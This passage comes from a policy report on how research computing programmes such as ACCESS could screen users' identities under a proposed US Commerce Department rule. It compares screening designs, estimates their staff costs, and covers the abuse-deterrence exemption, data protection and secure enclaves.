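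Suspension can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The NSF centres froze the accounts of the miner's whole research group. That was sensible while the centres did not know who else was involved, but a group with a paper or thesis deadline could lose important work.

A federation's strongest sanction against a university is to remove it. *Trust and Identity Assurance in Research and Education Identity Federations* (Vaghetti, 2024) explains that each federation publishes a signed list of its members and their technical details, which services use to confirm that a login is genuine. If the federation deletes a university's entry, services that rely on the list stop accepting that university's logins. After a dispute process, InCommon can delete the entry of a member that persistently fails its baseline rules. eduGAIN deals with the national federations and has no direct agreement with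 the university.

Federations have good reason to avoid removing a university, because removal would cut off all its students and staff from journals and online services over a weakness that might concern a few supercomputer users. Withdrawing an assurance label is a milder sanction. Italy's federation checks a university's declaration before adding such a label to its entry, and it could withdraw the label if the university stopped meeting the standard. Only services that require the label would then refuse the university's users.

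A computing site can also act alone by refusing logins from one university or requiring extra checks for that university's users. Bristol's access terms make the user's university liable for what the user does, so Bristol could also seek the cost of an incident from a careless university without affecting anyone's access to journals.

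## Ways to add screening and what they cost

The computing site, the user's home institution or a central body, such as a login proxy or allocation programme, could run extra checks. A fourth design, which could be combined with any of these, makes the checks stricter for larger allocations. The table compares all four, assuming that a rule like the Commerce proposal makes the computing site accountable to the government.

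| Design | Who is liable | What data moves | What fails if one party errs | New work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every site screens its own users | The site | Identity documents, to each site | One site admits the wrong person | A check at every site a person uses |
| The home institution certifies them | The site by law, the university by contract | An assurance value | Every site that trusts the university admits the person | A yearly certificate from each university |
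| A central office screens everyone | The site by law, the office by contract | Identity documents, once | Every site admits the person | One check per person |
| Checks tighten with project size | As above, depending on who does the checks | Nothing extra from most users | A project in too low a tier escapes the closer checks | Mostly on larger projects |

Screening by each site is closest to the Commerce proposal, because the organisation that faces the penalties also sees the evidence. It also limits the effect of a mistake, since a forged passport that staff in Illinois accept doesn't give access to a machine in Texas. But a researcher with time on three machines has to prove their identity three times, and three sites then hold their passport details.

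If the home institution certifies its users, the documents stay there, but the site has to defend a check it never saw. A contract like Bristol's can make the university pay for damage, but the site still has its duty to the regulator.

A central office avoids repeated checks, and ACCESS already has a way to set common rules. According to ACCESS, its allocations team maintains the policies with advice from the sites, and the NSF approves them. The Commerce proposal would need a small change first, because it lets only pure resellers adopt another provider's identification programme. A central collection of passport scans would also attract thieves, but the office could reduce that risk by deleting each scan after the check, since the proposal accepts a description of a document in place of a copy.

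### Staff hours for checking everyone

In its cost analysis, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) assumed that collecting and verifying one new customer's details takes about 20 minutes and costs $39. It allowed 80 hours to write an identification programme. Keeping the programme up to date and certifying it would take between 49 and 341 hours a year, depending mainly on how often the provider has to revise it.

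The estimates below apply these figures to ACCESS, assuming that the average user has accounts at two sites and that 20 organisations run the machines. ACCESS's *Impact* page reports 58,952 users with an allocation between September 2022 and June 2026, or about 15,700 a year, from 2,082 institutions. For certification by home institutions, the estimates also assume that universities have already checked their own people and spend time only on the yearly certificate, which Commerce estimates takes 13 to 29 hours.

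| Design | Identity checks | Yearly paperwork | Total hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site | 10,500 | 980 to 6,800 | 11,400 to 17,300 |
| Home institutions | No new checks | 27,000 to 60,000 | 27,000 to 60,000 |
| Central office | 5,200 | 49 to 341 | 5,300 to 5,600 |

Certification by home institutions comes out as the most time-consuming option, even though the universities have already done the checks. The average institution gains only seven or eight ACCESS users a year, and checking all of them from scratch would take about two and a half hours, much less than the certificate. Certification would compare better in a country whose federation has fewer, larger members. The Australian federation supports more than 90,000 researchers at about 103 organisations (AAF, 2025), so yearly certificates there would take only 1,300 to 3,000 hours.

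### A tiered scheme

Research programmes such as ACCESS already vary their reviews with the size of a request. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada accepts applications to its main competition only from projects that need at least 200 core-years of CPU time or 25 units of GPU time. It set these minimums partly to limit how many applications need peer review. A screening scheme could also vary its checks with the size of a request.

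| Project size | Checks | Projects a year | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 GPU hours | University login, sanctions-list search, short form on subject and partners | 1,600 | 12,800 |
| 10,000 to 70,000 GPU hours | The same, plus verified identity for every member | 340 | 2,720 |
| Above 70,000 GPU hours | The same, plus a purpose review and a training report | 60 | 480 |

The lower threshold equals a British Gateway award. On H100-class chips, the upper one is enough for about 10²³ FLOP, the EU's threshold for a general-purpose model.

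The project numbers are assumptions for a programme about the size of ACCESS. ACCESS processed nearly 1,200 project requests in its first year, and more than 2,000 projects are now active in a typical month. The table uses 2,000 new projects a year with eight people each, or 16,000 people, which is roughly the number of new users each year. The split between tiers is a guess, since ACCESS awards credits rather than GPU hours.

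Screening by project size alone would miss the biologist's small enzyme model, so the short form has to ask about sensitive subjects, such as training on sequences from dangerous viruses. A "yes" should lead to a purpose review whatever the project's size. The estimate assumes that 2 percent of the smaller projects, or about 40 a year, will go to this review.

| Task | Calculation | Hours a year |
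|---|---|---|
| Resolving possible sanctions-list matches | 5% of 16,000 people, 10 minutes each | 133 |
| Reading the short forms | 2,000 projects, 5 minutes each | 167 |
| Verifying identities | 75% of 3,200 people, 20 minutes each | 800 |
| Reviewing the purpose of large projects | 60 projects, 8 hours each | 480 |
| Reviewing smaller projects in sensitive subjects | 40 projects, 8 hours each | 320 |
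| Preparing training reports | 60 projects, 4 hours each | 240 |
| Maintaining and certifying the programme | Commerce's low and high estimates | 49 to 341 |
| Total | | 2,189 to 2,481 |

The identity line is based on a quarter of users arriving with proof of identity from their university at medium assurance or higher. That is close to the 23 percent of identity providers that supplied such proof when LUMI tried to make it compulsory. Each purpose review is budgeted at three hours for each of two reviewers and two hours for a coordinator.

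In total, the work would take about one and a half full-time people and, at Commerce's hourly rates, cost $260,000 to $300,000 a year. For comparison, ACCESS's *Allocations Process* page names two staff who run the process, and its *Our Team* page lists at least 23 people on the wider allocations team. Applying every check to every project would take about 20,600 to 20,900 hours, or roughly 12 full-time people. Purpose reviews would account for 16,000 of those hours and identity checks for only 4,000, so the thresholds save money mainly by limiting how many proposals experts read.

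The result depends heavily on two of the guesses. If 200 projects exceeded the upper threshold instead of 60, the scheme would need another 1,680 staff hours, or one more person. Machine capacity limits how many projects can be that large. The 8 million GPU hours in Britain's 2026 open access call, for example, could support at most 114 of them.

The cost of an identity check is also uncertain. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), or i2Coalition, cites a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. At those prices, the scheme's 2,400 identity checks would cost $1.2 million to $10.8 million, compared with about $94,000 at Commerce's price. Bank reviews probably include companies with complicated ownership, so checking a professor with a passport and a university login should cost far less, though checking a start-up that uses the same machine might not.

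The estimate also leaves out software. One i2Coalition member thought a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up an identification programme. A research system would already have a login proxy and a project portal, but would still have to add document checks and secure storage.

A team could try to avoid the thresholds by splitting one large project into several small ones. The programme should therefore add up the hours awarded to the same people over a year, including any extensions. A Gateway team that receives the usual 50 percent top-up would go from 10,000 to 15,000 hours and would then have to verify its members. ACCESS could add up the hours using its central usage records, but LUMI could not.

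Commercial providers often use warning signs rather than size to decide whom to check. In *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), providers describe comparing a new customer's network address, location, e-mail domain and payment details. If these don't match, the provider may ask the person to turn off a VPN or show identification on camera. A research system could do the same when a member of a small project claims to work in Leeds but always connects from another continent.

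### The exemption for abuse-deterrence programmes

Under § 7.306 of the Commerce proposal, a provider could get an exemption from the identification rules by running an approved programme against abuse. The provider would list warning signs ("red flags") and set out how it detects and responds to them. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the programme, and staff would need training. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting the exemption.

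Nobody can apply for it while the proposal is dormant. If the department revived the rule, research systems could meet some of its requirements with what they already have.

| Requirement | Existing practice in research computing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Identify warning signs | Mismatched e-mail addresses, signs of cryptocurrency mining, unusual logins | A written list for each provider |
| Detect them | Portal checks and job monitoring | Few ways to detect a harmful purpose |
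| Respond | Account suspension, and a shared suspension list on EGI's grid | No common response across all sites |
| Oversee the programme | Site security teams | Formal senior approval and training |
| Share detection with others | Sirtfi contacts and grid security teams | Joint analysis of data |

InCommon and similar bodies vouch for logins but offer no computing, so a research federation could not apply as a whole, and each American computing site would have to apply as a provider. Under the text reproduced by AGORA, the Secretary may also exempt a "specific type of Account", which could in principle cover every account on a peer-reviewed allocation. That would suit ACCESS much better than 20 separate applications. But the detailed procedure covers only providers and their foreign resellers, so the department would have to explain how to request an exemption for a type of account.

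The department would also give credit for joining a consortium that shares ways of detecting abuse. Kelly and Saade, whose work Microsoft partly funded, recommend starting with American cloud providers of all sizes and later inviting reputable foreign ones. University computing sites could count as such providers. An identity federation would have more difficulty qualifying, because Kelly and Saade would limit non-governmental members to organisations that can see malicious activity directly and, ideally, act on it.

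They advise against making government agencies permanent members, partly because customers might mistake the consortium for a surveillance programme. They also raise constitutional limits on government searches. Many American supercomputers belong to state universities or federal laboratories, which are public bodies, so a research consortium would need legal advice on these limits before sharing user data.

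Kelly and Saade recommend a technology called federated learning, which is unrelated to federated logins. Each member trains a common detection model on its own user records, which never leave the site, and sends the updated model weights to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns an improved model. Members can add random noise to the updates for more privacy, but this may make the model less accurate. Research sites would have few confirmed cases of abuse to learn from, and a model trained mainly on commercial customers might mistake unusual science for an attack.

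The i2Coalition argues that the exemption could be more burdensome than the identification rules it replaces, because one of the listed warning signs is suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can notice only if it collects such evidence. This matters less to a research site, where every login already includes a name and an institution. The i2Coalition also objects that the proposal gives no deadline for a decision and would let the department revoke an exemption at any time, which affects providers and research sites alike. A site that lost its exemption would suddenly need a full identification programme. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a right to appeal and at least two years to set up such a programme.

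An exempt site would still need the training reports in the top tier of the scheme above, because the exemption does not cover § 7.308. The export licence rule that Morrison Foerster describes would also apply, because it is separate from the proposal.

### The claim that KYC does little against abuse

The strongest evidence critics cite is a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), which advises the US president. As quoted by the i2Coalition, it concluded that checking foreign customers' identities "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. According to a draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (2023), the White House had asked the committee to study voluntary action by internet companies. A study with that remit could be expected to prefer voluntary measures, but its reasons still need an answer.

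Critics argue that attackers could get around identity checks. Voci points out that skilled attackers steal genuine accounts and so appear to be Americans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a strong criminal market in stolen cloud accounts, many of them dormant. The institute's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) adds that attackers could recruit Americans to open accounts for them, and that the checks would only inconvenience a foreign government.

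The 2020 supercomputer intrusions support the point about stolen accounts. To counter that threat, a research system should first pay for second login factors, short-lived keys and closing dormant accounts. Kelly and Saade similarly recommend managing risk for as long as an account exists rather than mainly when it opens.

The criticism is weaker for large allocations. Attackers who route their traffic through American servers need small, disposable machines and can abandon an account as soon as anyone becomes suspicious. Someone who wants 100,000 GPU hours from a public programme has to win an award and use it for weeks under the same name. A false identity is harder to maintain for that long, and a verified name gives investigators somewhere to start. This is a reason to require identity checks for allocations above a threshold rather than for every trial account.

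Neither side has measured whether identity checks reduce attacks. The i2Coalition is right that the department offered no data showing that they do, but the coalition's own comments contain no trial showing that the checks fail. Most of the critics also represent companies that would have to pay for the checks.

### Data protection

A European university that sends passport details to an American supercomputer site has to justify it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A legal duty can justify it only if the duty comes from EU or member-state law, so a US Commerce Department rule would not qualify. The university would need another legal ground and a lawful way to send the data abroad. It would also have to show that the site needed each detail.

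Voci warns that European regulators already distrust American access to personal data and that the identification rules could increase that distrust. The warning comes from a business lobby, but the same problem would affect a research site that asked hundreds of European universities for copies of documents.

The simplest approach is to send the results of checks instead of the evidence behind them. An assurance value and the name of the home institution are usually enough at first. The site should request more only when the result is unclear or the project passes a threshold. In the tiered scheme, about 12,800 of the 16,000 people would never have to show an identity document to anyone new.

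Commerce made a similar compromise when it left national identification numbers out of the required details, because respondents had said verifying them would be too burdensome. In Britain, Tom and colleagues plan to publish template privacy policies for sites that adopt MyAccessID. The templates should save each site from writing its own, but they won't settle whether a particular data transfer is lawful.

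### Small institutions and missing documents

A large university can spread the cost of certification over hundreds of supercomputer users, while a small college may have only one, such as a computational chemist. If a programme accepted only users certified by their institution, the college might decide that certifying one person wasn't worth the work, and the chemist would lose access. AAF already lists limited access for smaller institutions among the problems in Australian research.

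A central office can prevent this by checking anyone whose institution doesn't send an assurance value. This costs the college nothing and takes 20 minutes of the programme's staff time. Voci also asks for lighter duties for small providers. That would help a university with one modest cluster, as long as the duties depended on the computing it offered and not on its number of employees.

Some researchers can't easily produce a strong identity document. A refugee may have left without a passport, and a scientist in exile may be unable to renew one because they fled the government that issued it. An app that reads passport chips would reject both, even if their colleagues know them well.

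Both the Commerce proposal and REFEDS' medium level allow other evidence. A research programme could therefore accept refugee papers or a written confirmation from a recognised authority, and let the rest of the team start work in the meantime. The first tier requires no identity document, so a doctoral student could still begin a small project. ACCESS deliberately let graduate students lead projects under its smallest awards, and an identity check at that level would put some of them off.

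### Secure enclaves on the AI Research Resource

Health researchers have long used trusted research environments to apply strict controls to sensitive work without imposing them on everyone else. These are closed computer systems where approved people can analyse confidential data but cannot freely take it away. A British project called FRIDGE is now building such environments inside the AI Research Resource. The Alan Turing Institute leads the project, with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol.

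FRIDGE has a working prototype, according to DARE UK, which supports the project as part of its work on sensitive-data research. A researcher starts in an existing trusted environment, which sends the job to a protected part of the supercomputer, where it runs in isolation. The results then return to the original environment. The team has been testing the design on Dawn and plans to continue on Isambard-AI. It will publish the software, legal agreements and policies so that others can reuse them.

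If the design works at full scale, patient records and open academic projects could share a supercomputer under different rules. The programme would not have to vet astronomers as strictly as people who handle hospital data.

The same method could help with the biologist's project. If a purpose review found that a model trained on virus sequences was valuable but risky, the allocator could require the team to train it in an enclave. Staff could then examine the request to release the finished weights before the model might reach other people. This would give the allocator a middle option between refusing the project and trusting the team completely.

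However, FRIDGE's designers built it to protect data, not to detect harmful research. An approved user could still train a dangerous model inside the enclave, and the staff who check the results may be looking for patients' names. The allocator would need reviewers who understand the biology, whose time would add to the eight hours allowed for the original purpose review.
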